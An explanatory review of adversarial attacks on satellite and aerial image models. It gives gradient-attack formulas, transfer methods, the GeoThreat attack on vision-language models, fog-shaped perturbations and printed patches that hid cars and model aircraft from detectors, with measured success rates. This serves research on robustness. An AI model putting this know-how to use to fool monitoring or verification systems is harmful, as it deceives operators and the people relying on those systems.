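Lehmann and colleagues found that the internal features of networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images changed less under corruption than those of networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A shift detector that relies on those features may therefore be less able to detect the corruption.

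A network can also classify an unfamiliar image correctly. The weakest classifier in Almansour and Tonguz's test labeled 84% of the UCMerced images correctly, so a shift detector that flagged every image would have sent mostly correct answers for review. *SHRUG-FM* therefore combines two measures of unfamiliarity with an estimate of the model's uncertainty on the task. In maps of burned land, higher unfamiliarity went with worse results under certain environmental conditions, and the uncertainty estimate helped discard many of the poor predictions.

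## How do small pixel changes fool scene classifiers?

Small pixel changes can fool a scene classifier when an attacker chooses each one to lower the score of the correct label. Each change has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up across the image's many pixels. In published tests, attackers with full access to an undefended classifier succeed on nearly every image. Without that access, success rates range from almost zero to over 90%, depending on the attack and on how closely the network used to design it resembles the target.

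### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one gives positive scores to ports and negative scores to farmland, and each of its weights is either 0.001 or −0.001. Its input is a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). The attacker may change each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

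To turn a port into farmland, the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. All the effects then point the same way:

shift in score = 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is far smaller:

typical shift = √150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

The aligned change is 388 times as strong as random noise of the same size. To match it, random noise would have to change each number by 388/255, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

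Suppose the classifier converts a score s into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and the original image scores 2, which means an 88% probability of "port". Random changes of 8/255 would move the score by about 0.01 and leave the probability at 88%, but aligned changes of the same size would lower the score by 4.7 and the probability to 6%.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but they often respond almost linearly to very small changes in their input. *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (2019) cites computer scientist Ian Goodfellow's explanation that adversarial examples arise from linear operations on inputs with very many dimensions.

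### The main gradient attacks

In a deep network, the attacker cannot read the right signs off a list of weights, but the gradient supplies them. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability for image x. The attacker's problem is then

maximize L(x*, y) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where x* is the altered image and ε is the most that any input number may change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gives an approximate answer in one step:

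x* = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss would rise as each input number increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number moves by the full ε. On the linear classifier, this produces the aligned change described above. Training uses the same kind of gradient, but to adjust the network's parameters rather than the image. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and moves the image in the direction that lowers that loss.

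One large step can go wrong because the gradient changes as the image changes. Iterative FGSM takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(t+1) = clip(x(t) + α × sign(∇L(x(t), y)))

The clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way but usually starts from a random point within the allowed range.

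A momentum version, MI-FGSM, also remembers earlier gradients:

g(t+1) = μ × g(t) + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

Here μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep, and each step changes the image by α × sign(g). Momentum builds up the directions that recur from step to step and cancels out those that keep reversing. The reversing directions are more likely to reflect quirks of a single network, which probably explains why momentum helps attacks transfer to other networks.

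AutoAttack runs several attacks, including one that needs no gradients, and chooses their step sizes automatically. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. This makes testers less likely to overestimate a network's robustness because of a badly tuned attack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after its two inventors, turns the problem around. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

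minimize ‖x* − x‖ subject to f(x*) ≠ y

In practice, the attacker replaces the strict condition with a penalty that shrinks as a wrong label gains probability. Mei and colleagues point out that minimizing the change makes an attack harder to see, while using the whole budget ε causes more errors.

### The first tests on overhead images

In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, one of the earliest studies of adversarial attacks on satellite images, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that receives several views of one location over time. They edited the images digitally but kept to practical limits that a physical attacker would face, such as altering only a small patch within the image.

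In 2020, Xu, Du and Zhang tested targeted and untargeted attacks on scene classifiers. They found that adversarial images computed on AlexNet fooled AlexNet but had much less effect on the newer ResNet and DenseNet.

Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, later measured the same pattern on AID. After one FGSM step computed on AlexNet, AlexNet mislabeled 89% of the test images, ResNet18 mislabeled 19%, and DenseNet201 mislabeled 12%. DenseNet201 already mislabeled almost 4% of the unaltered images, so the attack raised its error rate by only about 8 percentage points.

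In 2021, Chen, Xu and colleagues extended the tests to eight networks and six datasets, including both optical and radar scenes. In its review of earlier work, *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they confirmed adversarial examples exist across network designs and datasets. It was still unclear how often an attack would work on a network the attacker could not inspect.

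### Twenty-three classifiers on AID

Mei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on AID. They computed each attack on each of their 23 classifiers, then tested the altered images on all 23. This gives 529 pairs per attack, 23 white-box and 506 black-box.

In white-box tests, where the attack has full access to the classifier, AutoAttack reduced every classifier's accuracy to less than 0.05%, or at most two correct labels on 5,000 test images. FGSM was much weaker. At the smallest of three attack strengths, most classifiers still labeled over half the images correctly, even in white-box tests. At higher strengths, most classifiers' accuracy fell below 30%.

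Black-box attacks did less damage. FGSM at its smallest strength and the Carlini-Wagner attack both had almost no effect. Carlini-Wagner perhaps transferred poorly because it stops as soon as an image crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is unlikely to lie in exactly the same place. MI-FGSM was the strongest attack overall, both with and without access to the target.

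How well an attack transferred depended on the families of the network it was computed on and the network it targeted. Images altered to fool ResNet-50 also fooled ResNets with 18, 34, 101 and 152 layers. But attacks transferred poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, and just as poorly in the other direction. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design would therefore do better to compute the attack on several kinds of network at once.

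Using a larger network gave no protection against white-box attacks. In black-box tests, larger versions of a network were generally harder to fool, although the second-largest version often did best. Lightweight networks designed for phones were easier to fool in white-box attacks, but attacks computed on them transferred less well to other networks.

All 23 entries in the benchmark are standard, undefended networks, and none was adversarially trained. Comparing them can show which networks share weaknesses and which ones can be fooled by a generic attack that needs little compute. But because all 23 score effectively zero under AutoAttack, the benchmark cannot identify a network that would withstand a determined attacker with full access to the model.

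The white-box rankings under weaker attacks are also unstable. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 ranked first under the weakest FGSM attack, but the convolutional network ResNeXt-50 ranked first at the two higher strengths. Mei and colleagues conclude that transformers resist attacks better, especially in black-box tests, but no transformer is among the top five under white-box PGD or MI-FGSM. Both top fives include two lightweight networks, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV3, even though lightweight networks were generally easier to fool.

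### Attacks that transfer: Mixup-Attack and UAE-RS

An attacker who estimates a target's gradient by changing one input number at a time needs about 150,000 queries for a single gradient of a 224-by-224 color image. Other methods need far fewer queries but can still need many, and sending that many nearly identical images may attract attention. Transfer attacks avoid this problem because they need no queries.

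Xu and Ghamisi designed their Mixup-Attack to transfer well. It rests on the observation that the early layers of different networks respond to similar edges and textures, even when their later layers differ. The attack therefore disturbs early features as well as the final label:

1. Average ten training images from ten different classes into one blended image.
2. Pass the blended image and the image under attack through the surrogate, and record the features after its first pooling layer, a layer that shrinks the feature maps.
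3. Change the image under attack so that its early features move toward those of the blend and the loss on its correct label rises.
4. Repeat for five steps, with momentum.

The quantity that the attack maximizes is

L = L_mix + β × L_ce

L_ce is the usual classification loss. L_mix is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, so raising L_mix pulls the two sets of features together. A variant called Mixcut-Attack stacks ten horizontal strips from the ten images instead of averaging the images.

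The table gives the percentage of AID test images that each of six networks mislabeled. Xu and Ghamisi computed all the attacks on ResNet18, so the first row is a white-box test.

| Target network | Unaltered images | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Mixcut-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5.2 | 82.2 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| ResNet101 | 7.1 | 29.4 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.5 | 31.7 | 75.9 | 89.8 |
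| VGG16 | 10.0 | 28.7 | 71.2 | 86.5 |
| RegNetX-16GF | 4.2 | 22.7 | 60.5 | 86.7 |
| AlexNet | 10.3 | 22.5 | 47.8 | 81.7 |

FGSM is at a disadvantage here because it took one step, while the other attacks took five steps of the same size and so could change a pixel up to five times as much.

Much of Mixcut-Attack's lead over iterative FGSM also comes from momentum, which the competing attacks lacked. Xu and Ghamisi measured each part's contribution by attacking Inception-v3, another convolutional network, through ResNet18. On AID, the classification loss alone produced 56.4% errors. Adding the early-feature term raised this to 61.3%, and momentum raised it further to 76.5%. The early-feature term contributed more in Mixup-Attack on UCMerced, accounting for 33 of the 39 points gained.

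Xu and Ghamisi released their altered images as a dataset called UAE-RS, so that other researchers could test networks without computing an attack. It contains 1,050 scenes from UCMerced and 5,000 from AID, all altered by running Mixcut-Attack against ResNet18. They tested ResNet18 and 15 other networks. Those 15 labeled 88% to 96% of the unaltered AID images correctly, but only 6% to 23% of the altered ones. On UCMerced, their accuracy fell from 90–98% to 17–41%.

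The "universal" in UAE (universal adversarial examples) refers to the many networks that each perturbation fools. Each image in the dataset has its own perturbation rather than one shared pattern. All 16 networks are convolutional, so the results do not cover transfer to transformers, which was weak in the tests by Mei and colleagues. A fixed set of altered images is also an easier test than a live attacker, because a developer can train a network to handle those images without making it safe from new ones.

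UAE-RS also includes ten large images for segmentation, where results vary more. Xu and Ghamisi scored the segmentation models with F1, which combines precision and recall. On aerial images of Vaihingen, Germany, SegNet's F1 fell from 78.7 to 17.8. On satellite images of Zurich, PSPNet's F1 fell only from 77.6 to 65.4.

Attacks are still difficult to transfer between models in some tasks. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six models that compare two images of the same place and label what changed. Attacks passed directly from one model to another were considerably weaker than white-box attacks. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) argues that existing attacks make too little use of the distinctive features of overhead images, such as their complex and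 varied backgrounds.

### Attacks through public pretrained models

*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) notes that some surrogate attacks assume the attacker can obtain part of the target's training or validation data and see its predictions. The paper examines a risk of building on public pretrained models. A developer who adapts such a model to a private task may keep the new classifier secret, but anyone can download the original weights.

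A private network adapted from a public one usually stays similar to it, particularly in its early layers. A perturbation that disrupts the public network's features will therefore probably disrupt the private network's too. The attacker may not need to know which classes the private network recognizes.

*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar risk for vision-language models such as GeoChat, which join a pretrained image encoder to a language model. Its attack uses five public versions of CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, as surrogates and requires no access to the target model.

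The attacker picks a second image that shows the desired false content, such as a parking lot. GeoThreat then alters the original image so that the CLIP encoders represent the two images similarly. It separately matches a summary of the whole image and the features of the half of its patches that matter most for the change. The attack runs for 300 steps and can change each input value by up to 16/255. In one example, it made several models describe a residential area as parking lots and cars.

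Fu and colleagues tested attacks on image captioning with 500 pairs of images, each with one image from UCMerced and one from another scene dataset, SIRI-WHU. Each image in a pair served once as the original and once as the source of false content. An attack succeeded if a language model rated the resulting caption more than 0.5 similar, on a scale of 0 to 1, to the caption for the false content. No caption of an unaltered image passed this threshold. The table gives the success rates in percent.

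| Model under attack | UCMerced images altered | SIRI-WHU images altered |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.2 | 80.8 |
| GeoChat | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| TeoChat | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | 70.6 |

Specializing in overhead images gave GeoChat and TeoChat little or no protection. When Fu and colleagues asked for scene labels on AID instead of captions, both were more vulnerable than the general models.

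Attacks succeed much more often when they use several encoders. On the UCMerced images, an older attack, AttackVLM, succeeded against GeoChat in 4% to 16% of cases with a single CLIP encoder and in 30% with all five. The best of the earlier attacks, SSA-CWA, succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 30% of cases on the same images, compared with 50% for GeoThreat.

GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so its result does not measure the risk to current leading systems. The permitted change of 16/255 is twice the 8/255 in the linear example and could be visible as faint texture on smooth surfaces such as water. A caption can also pass the 0.5 threshold without matching every detail of the false content.

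Classifiers built on CLIP, such as RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP, may face a similar risk because an attacker can download the original CLIP weights. Fu and colleagues did not attack these two models, so it is unclear how well the attack would transfer.

### FogFool: an attack disguised as weather

Zhuang and colleagues took another approach with FogFool, published in April 2026. Instead of limiting how much each pixel may change, they limit the shape of the change so that it resembles fog. FogFool starts with Perlin noise, a method from computer graphics for drawing smooth random patterns such as clouds. It adds six layers of this noise, each with half the strength and twice the detail of the one before, to make a fog mask with values between 0 and 1. It then blends the mask into the image:

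fog layer = 0.8 × mask + 0.2

attacked image = 0.6 × fog layer + 0.4 × original image

FogFool computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask and adjusts the mask in 20 steps of 1/255, with momentum. After each step, it smooths the mask so it still looks like fog.

These changes are large by the usual measure. Where the mask is 0.5, a pixel with a brightness of 0.3 rises to 0.48, an increase of 46 steps on the 255-step scale. A black pixel under the densest fog rises by 153 steps, about 19 times the common limit of 8. Anyone looking at the image can see the fog, but it avoids suspicion because fog is ordinary.

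The part of the change that FogFool optimizes is much smaller. A change of 20 steps in the mask is multiplied by 0.8 and 0.6, so it changes the final image by at most about 10 steps, ignoring the smoothing. Zhuang and colleagues found that unoptimized fog of the same density left most classifiers with over 90% of their clean accuracy. The ordinary fog therefore mainly hides the small adjustment, which causes most of the errors.

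In white-box attacks, where the attacker has full access to the target classifier, FogFool fooled the classifiers on 96.8% of the UCMerced images and 99.96% of the RESISC45 images that they had labeled correctly. AutoAttack did slightly better, at 99.8% and 100%.

FogFool's main advantage is in transfer, but this depends heavily on one old network. Zhuang and colleagues computed attacks on three networks together and tested them on five others. Of the seven competing attacks, TI-FGSM did best on average. It makes its perturbations less sensitive to small shifts of the image. The table compares its success rates with FogFool's.

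| Target network | UCMerced, FogFool | UCMerced, TI-FGSM | RESISC45, FogFool | RESISC45, TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.2 | 19.4 | 74.6 | 48.4 |
| VGG16 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 76.1 | 73.7 |
| ResNet101 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 89.1 | 87.0 |
| DenseNet201 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 91.3 | 87.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.6 | 68.9 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Average | 51.6 | 50.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |

Without AlexNet, TI-FGSM would lead by 5 points on UCMerced, and FogFool's lead on RESISC45 would shrink from 7 points to 3. AlexNet may cope badly with any fog, but the transfer comparison lacks the results for unoptimized fog needed to separate that weakness from the effect of the attack. All eight networks in the study are convolutional, so transfer to transformers is untested here too.

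The errors were concentrated in certain classes. Every network mostly mislabeled foggy images of chaparral, a dense shrubland, as forest. Other errors depended on the network. ResNet50 often predicted "golf course", and DenseNet201 often predicted "river". An untargeted attack can therefore have fairly predictable results, which might make it more useful to an attacker than its name suggests.

FogFool is a digital attack, although Zhuang and colleagues describe its fog as physically plausible. An attacker cannot shape real fog over a city to match a computed pattern, so they have to blend the pattern into the image file.

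### Who could edit the pixels?

In all the attacks on AID, UCMerced and similar datasets, researchers edit the image files directly. To do the same to an operational satellite system, an attacker would need to alter files somewhere between the sensor and the classifier.

Someone with that much access often has simpler options, such as replacing a tile with an older one, painting over a ship, or changing the classifier's output label. A faint perturbation is mainly useful if people also look at the images, because the scene still appears normal to them.

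Operators can also detect such edits without analyzing the image. If the ground station signs each file cryptographically, even the smallest change to a single pixel makes the signature invalid. Signing does not help if the attacker alters the file before the station signs it, or controls the computer that checks the signature.

Routine processing may also weaken the attack. When Zhuang and colleagues compressed attacked UCMerced images as JPEGs at quality 50, AutoAttack's success rate on ResNet50 fell from 100% to 28%, and FogFool's fell from 97% to 30%. An attacker would therefore do best to edit the final tiles just before classification, or to account for the processing when optimizing the attack. Resizing or re-tiling an image could have a similar effect, but this would need to be tested separately.

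When a site is imaged repeatedly, an attacker may have to alter every new image to maintain a false label. But comparing images gives only partial protection. In the change-detection tests by Yu and colleagues, altering the image from one date could also corrupt the predictions for the other date.

The threat is more realistic when the attacker supplies the images. A landowner might submit drone photographs to support a subsidy claim, or a company might document its own reforestation project. Neither would have to break into a system, and a valid signature would prove only who sent the file. GeoThreat fits this situation well because the attacker can prepare an image with public encoders and submit it to a model whose parameters are secret.

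When a satellite operator collects and protects its own imagery, pixel editing is mostly a risk from insiders or intruders. Attackers without access to the files would have to change something on the ground.

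## Can printed patches hide objects from aerial detectors?

Printed patches can hide objects from some aerial detectors, at least at close range. In footage of real cars filmed from 40 and 60 meters up, optimized patterns on or around the cars lowered the detector's confidence by 25% to 80%. In a test with model aircraft, a pattern on the ground around each plane made 10 of 20 detectors miss every plane. Neither experiment used a satellite. A patch that fits on a car roof would fill only about 11 pixels of a satellite image with 30-centimeter pixels, which may be too few for the pattern to work.

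### How a patch enters an image

Researchers optimize an adversarial patch by pasting it into existing photographs in software, and print it only at the end. Mei and colleagues write the pasting step as

x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, p is the patch, and M is the mask, a grid the same size as the image with a 1 wherever the patch lies and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two grids pixel by pixel. Suppose four neighboring pixels have brightness values of 90, 90, 200 and 200, where the first two show road and the last two show a car roof. If a dark patch of brightness 30 covers only the third pixel, the mask is 0, 0, 1, 0 and the result is 90, 90, 30, 200.

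The mask fixes the patch's size, shape and position. The optimization changes only the pixels under the mask, not the detector's parameters. It follows gradients, like the attacks on classifiers, but runs over hundreds of photographs so that one pattern works on many objects.

### What the objective measures

The optimization searches for the pattern with the lowest total loss. In the general form that Mei and colleagues give, the total has four terms:

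L = L_adv + α × L_tv + β × L_nps + γ × L_cam

The weights α, β and γ set how much the last three terms count.

L_adv is the detection loss, which measures how confident the detector still is. Many detectors give each box an objectness score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain any object. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, use the highest objectness score in the image as the loss. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, use the mean score of all detected objects. If three planes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.67. Lowering only the 0.8 or the 0.3 would reduce the mean but leave the maximum unchanged.

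Lian and colleagues leave out the class scores because lowering the score for "aircraft" tends to raise the score for some other class, and the detector would still draw a box around the plane.

L_tv, the total variation, measures a patch's roughness by adding up the differences between neighboring pixels, so a patch of one color scores zero and a fine checkerboard scores high. Cameras blur fine detail, so a pattern that depends on it would stop working. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of this term for patterns placed around cars. Without the term, the pattern lowered objectness scores by 33%. The best weight lowered them by 81%, while the heaviest made the pattern almost uniform and lowered them by only 47%. These tests were entirely digital, so the term helps even before printing, probably because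 the software shrinks the pattern to its size in the scene, which erases fine detail.

L_nps, the non-printability score, measures how far each color in the patch is from the nearest color a printer can produce. If a patch pixel has a brightness of 250 and the nearest printable value is 235, the pixel adds 15 to the score.

L_cam, the camouflage loss, measures the difference between the patch and a natural image, such as a photograph of grass. Optimized patches tend to have vivid colors and odd shapes, and this term makes them less conspicuous to people. Neither Du and colleagues nor Lian and colleagues used it. Their patches hide objects from software, but a person looking at the image could still notice the bright pattern.

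### On the object, beside it or around it

Much of the aerial work adapts a method from street level. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made cardboard patches that hid people from a detector based on YOLOv2, an early version of the one-stage detector YOLO. In 2020, den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues applied adversarial patches to overhead images in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*. Du and colleagues point out that this test was only digital, with no patches printed or photographed from the air. Adhikari and colleagues also studied patches to hide large military equipment from drone surveillance, again only digitally.

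A patch placed on the object stays in view and moves with it, but a small object leaves little room for a pattern. A larger patch covers more of the object, and the detector may then miss the object simply because it is covered.

Lian and colleagues checked for this by pasting random noise onto aircraft in place of the optimized pattern. They tested ten detectors, counting each one's detections on the unaltered images as 100%. The table gives the average precision that remained for six. In each row, the researchers computed the patches on the detector they were testing. "Swin" is a detector with a Swin transformer backbone, and YOLOv5n is the smallest of five YOLOv5 models.

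| Detector | Random noise on aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |

The paper's main result is a drop in average precision of up to 87.86%. That figure is the difference in percentage points between average precision with noise and with the patch for YOLOv2, the weakest detector. For YOLOv5n, the difference is 11 points.

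A patch beside the aircraft worked better than a patch on it against seven of the ten detectors. A patch can work without covering the plane because a detector's features for the plane also depend on the surrounding ground. That ground is usually smooth concrete, and a strange pattern on it changes those features.

Du and colleagues used the same idea for cars. They compared a sheet on the roof with three strips on the ground that form an open rectangle around the car. With the strips, an attacker could drive the car into the pattern without attaching anything to it.

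### Real cars filmed from above

Du and colleagues printed their patches and filmed three real cars. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, and each ground strip measured 3.2 by 0.2 meters. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters.

Du and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead images of cars. They assumed full access to the detector, which they describe as the worst case for the defender. Full access is also realistic when an operator uses an open-source detector.

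For the printed patches, the researchers took the car's average objectness score when the patch was present and divided it by the average score when it was absent. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch lowered the score by 75%. The table compares these reductions with those from the digital tests, in which software pasted the pattern into test images.

| Scene and placement | Random pattern, digital | Optimized patch, digital | Optimized patch, printed |
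|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

A patch can lower a car's detection score without hiding the car. In the car park, the detector gave unpatched cars scores of around 0.9, and Du and colleagues used 0.5 as the detection threshold. The roof patch lowered the white car's score by 25%, to about 0.67, so on average the detector would still find it. The blue car's score fell by 79%, to below 0.2.

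In the digital car park test, a random pattern on the roof halved the scores. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison, so part of the printed patches' effect may come simply from having a large colorful sheet on the roof.

### What changes between the screen and the street

In the side street, the printed roof patch worked about as well as the digital version. The strips around the car worked best in digital tests but worst outdoors.

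A June 2026 study by Woo and Lee examines this reversal. It reuses the physical results published by Du and colleagues but adds new digital tests and a layout with strips on only two sides of the car. In the digital tests, the full set of strips again did best, lowering objectness scores by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch and 67% for the two-sided layout.

They suggest that the strips depend on an exact arrangement of car, pattern and road. Software reproduces this arrangement perfectly in every image, but outdoors, a slightly misplaced strip, a different viewpoint or something blocking part of the pattern can disturb it. A roof patch stays in the same position on the car regardless of its surroundings.

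The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two tests of the printed strips, one with the grey car and one with the white car, and the effect differed greatly between them, at 57% and 25%.

Distance may explain some of the other losses. In the sun, the roof patch lowered the parked grey car's score by 75% in the side street and 49% in the car park, and the white car's score by 71% and 25%. The drone used in the car park was 1.5 times as far away as the camera on the building used for the side street. But the two scenes also differed in camera, viewing angle and background, and each had its own optimized patch, so the comparison doesn't isolate distance.

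Light and movement had smaller effects. For the white car in the side street, the reduction was 71% in the sun and 80% in the shade. For the grey car, it was about 75% in both. The reduction fell to 66% when the grey car moved, but movement made no difference for the white car. With so few cars, these small differences are only weak evidence that light or movement matters.

Printing also changes a patch's colors, and no test here measured the resulting loss separately. Woo and Lee cite a newer method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) that adjusts how a patch blends with the scene to address the mismatch between its digital and physical appearance.

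### Optimizing for weather

To make the roof patch work all year, Du and colleagues added simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn leaves and changes in sunlight to the training images. The resulting patch was less effective than one trained without weather, even on test images with simulated weather. On ordinary test images of the side street, it lowered scores by 60%, compared with 71% for the patch trained without weather. With simulated weather, the reductions were 56% and 62%. The car park results showed the same pattern.

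Woo and Lee repeated the comparison and reached the same conclusion. They suggest that fog, rain and strong changes in brightness partly mask the pattern during training, so the optimization produces a more general but weaker pattern.

But their own results point in two directions. They also measured mAP, which was 56.2 on unpatched images. A successful patch lowers it.

| Placement | Score reduction, trained without weather | Score reduction, trained with weather | mAP, trained without weather | mAP, trained with weather |
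|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 53.8% | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Around the car | 85.5% | 79.4% | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| On two sides | 67.4% | 66.5% | 10.9 | 5.5 |

Weather training made every patch weaker as measured by objectness score but stronger as measured by mAP. The same was true in the three tests on images with simulated weather. Woo and Lee note that mAP also depends on where the detector draws its boxes, so the weather-trained patches may displace boxes or cause false alarms without lowering the objectness scores as much. Someone trying to hide a car would learn more from how often the detector finds it at a normal threshold.

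Neither study tested the idea in real weather. Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without weather. Their simulated weather came from software written for road scenes, and Woo and Lee's version also draws rain as streaks, which would not appear in a satellite image. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how a printed patch would perform in real fog or after snowfall.

### Twenty detectors and 18 model aircraft

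The widest comparison of printed patches uses scale models. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Contextual Background Attack, which leaves the aircraft unmarked. The pattern fills a square of ground around the plane's outline, so it can be as large as the plane and touch it on every side. The paper compared this attack with three older kinds of patch on 20 detectors. Mei and colleagues later included the same results in their benchmark. The two papers also share authors, so they are not independent evidence.

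The scene was a 1:400 model with 18 aircraft. For each detector and patch, the researchers averaged the detector's confidence over the 18 planes, counting any confidence below 0.2 as zero. For example, with the 2022 patch on the aircraft, YOLOv2 found one plane with a confidence of 0.69 and missed the other 17, so its average was 0.69 / 18, or about 0.04.

The table shows seven of the detectors, each tested against patches computed on that detector. The "Thys" column covers the street-level method of Thys and colleagues, and the next two columns cover the patches that Lian and colleagues developed in 2022.

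| Detector | No patch | Thys, on aircraft | 2022 patch, on aircraft | 2022 patch, beside aircraft | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| SSD | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
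| Swin | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Patches on the aircraft hid them from YOLOv2 and SSD but barely affected YOLOv3, YOLOv5n and Swin. The background patch left those three detecting almost nothing. With it, 10 of the 20 detectors tested found no planes, and the highest average confidence was VarifocalNet's 0.44.

Patches beside the aircraft barely worked in the model scene. Such a patch cut YOLOv2's average precision by 79% in the digital test, but in the model scene it lowered the detector's confidence only from 0.86 to 0.77. Together with the weak results for strips around real cars, this is evidence that a pattern separate from its target transfers poorly to the physical world.

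The background patch seems to be an exception, but its digital and physical tests used different attacks. In the digital test, software pasted the patch beside the planes, because the outline would not have fitted every type of aircraft, and Swin kept 60% of its average precision. In the physical test, a model scene, each plane stood in the middle of its pattern, and Swin detected almost none of them.

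### When the attacker lacks the target detector

An attacker without access to the target detector would usually have to compute the patch on a surrogate model. The choice of surrogate made a large difference. A background patch computed on YOLOv5n kept average confidence at 0.21 or less for 18 of the other 19 detectors, and seven of those found no planes. Both papers state that no detector exceeded 0.208 under this attack, but their full tables list 0.39 for YOLOv5m, a larger model of the same family.

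A background patch optimized against YOLOv2 transferred poorly to other detectors. YOLOv3, Swin and the five YOLOv5 models still had confidences between 0.82 and 0.89. Lian and colleagues suspect that because a crude pattern is enough to defeat a weak detector like YOLOv2, optimizing against it doesn't produce a pattern that works on better detectors. They did not test this explanation.

The largest YOLOv5 model, YOLOv5x, remained hard to fool with patches from non-YOLO detectors, keeping an average confidence between 0.29 and 0.84.

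All 20 detectors were trained on the same dataset, DOTA. This probably makes transfer easier than in practice, where an operator may have trained a detector on private images from a different sensor.

### Why YOLOv2 fell and newer detectors held

One proposed reason is that YOLOv2 makes its predictions on a single coarse grid, while YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 use three grids of different fineness, so a patch that suppresses a plane on one grid may leave it visible on another. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes YOLOv3's resistance to YOLOv2 patches partly to its better detection of small objects. But SSD also predicts at several scales, and patches on the aircraft defeated it almost as thoroughly as they did YOLOv2, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

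A detector's general quality may matter more, since YOLOv5, YOLOv3 and Swin were also the three best detectors on the clean DOTA images in Mei and colleagues' benchmark. A detector that has learned to recognize a plane from its wings, tail or nose can still find it when a patch covers the middle. YOLOv5 may also benefit from its standard training, which uses mosaics in which some planes have parts missing. Neither paper includes experiments that would separate these causes, such as retraining one detector with and without mosaics.

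A background patch harmed detection far more, even though it leaves every part of the plane visible. Lian and colleagues had noticed that patches work better when they are larger and closer to the target, and a background patch is both. It also replaces the plain ground that normally surrounds a plane, and their maps of the detector's attention suggested that this ground is important for detection.

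The result also depends on the patch's specific pattern, not just its size and position. When Lian and colleagues placed the older 2022 patches in the same position and at the same size, the predictions hardly changed. A plain colored sheet under the planes would have been a useful further check.

The background patches also worked from several angles and under several kinds of light, and no protected plane scored above 0.2. Lian and colleagues show these tests as example images without giving the range of angles or brightness, so it is unclear when the attack begins to fail.

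### What the model-aircraft test leaves open

An average confidence does not show how many planes a detector missed. An average of 0.45 could mean that it found half of the planes with a confidence of 0.9 and missed the rest, or that it found all of them with a confidence of 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, an operator would see half of the planes in the first case and none in the second.

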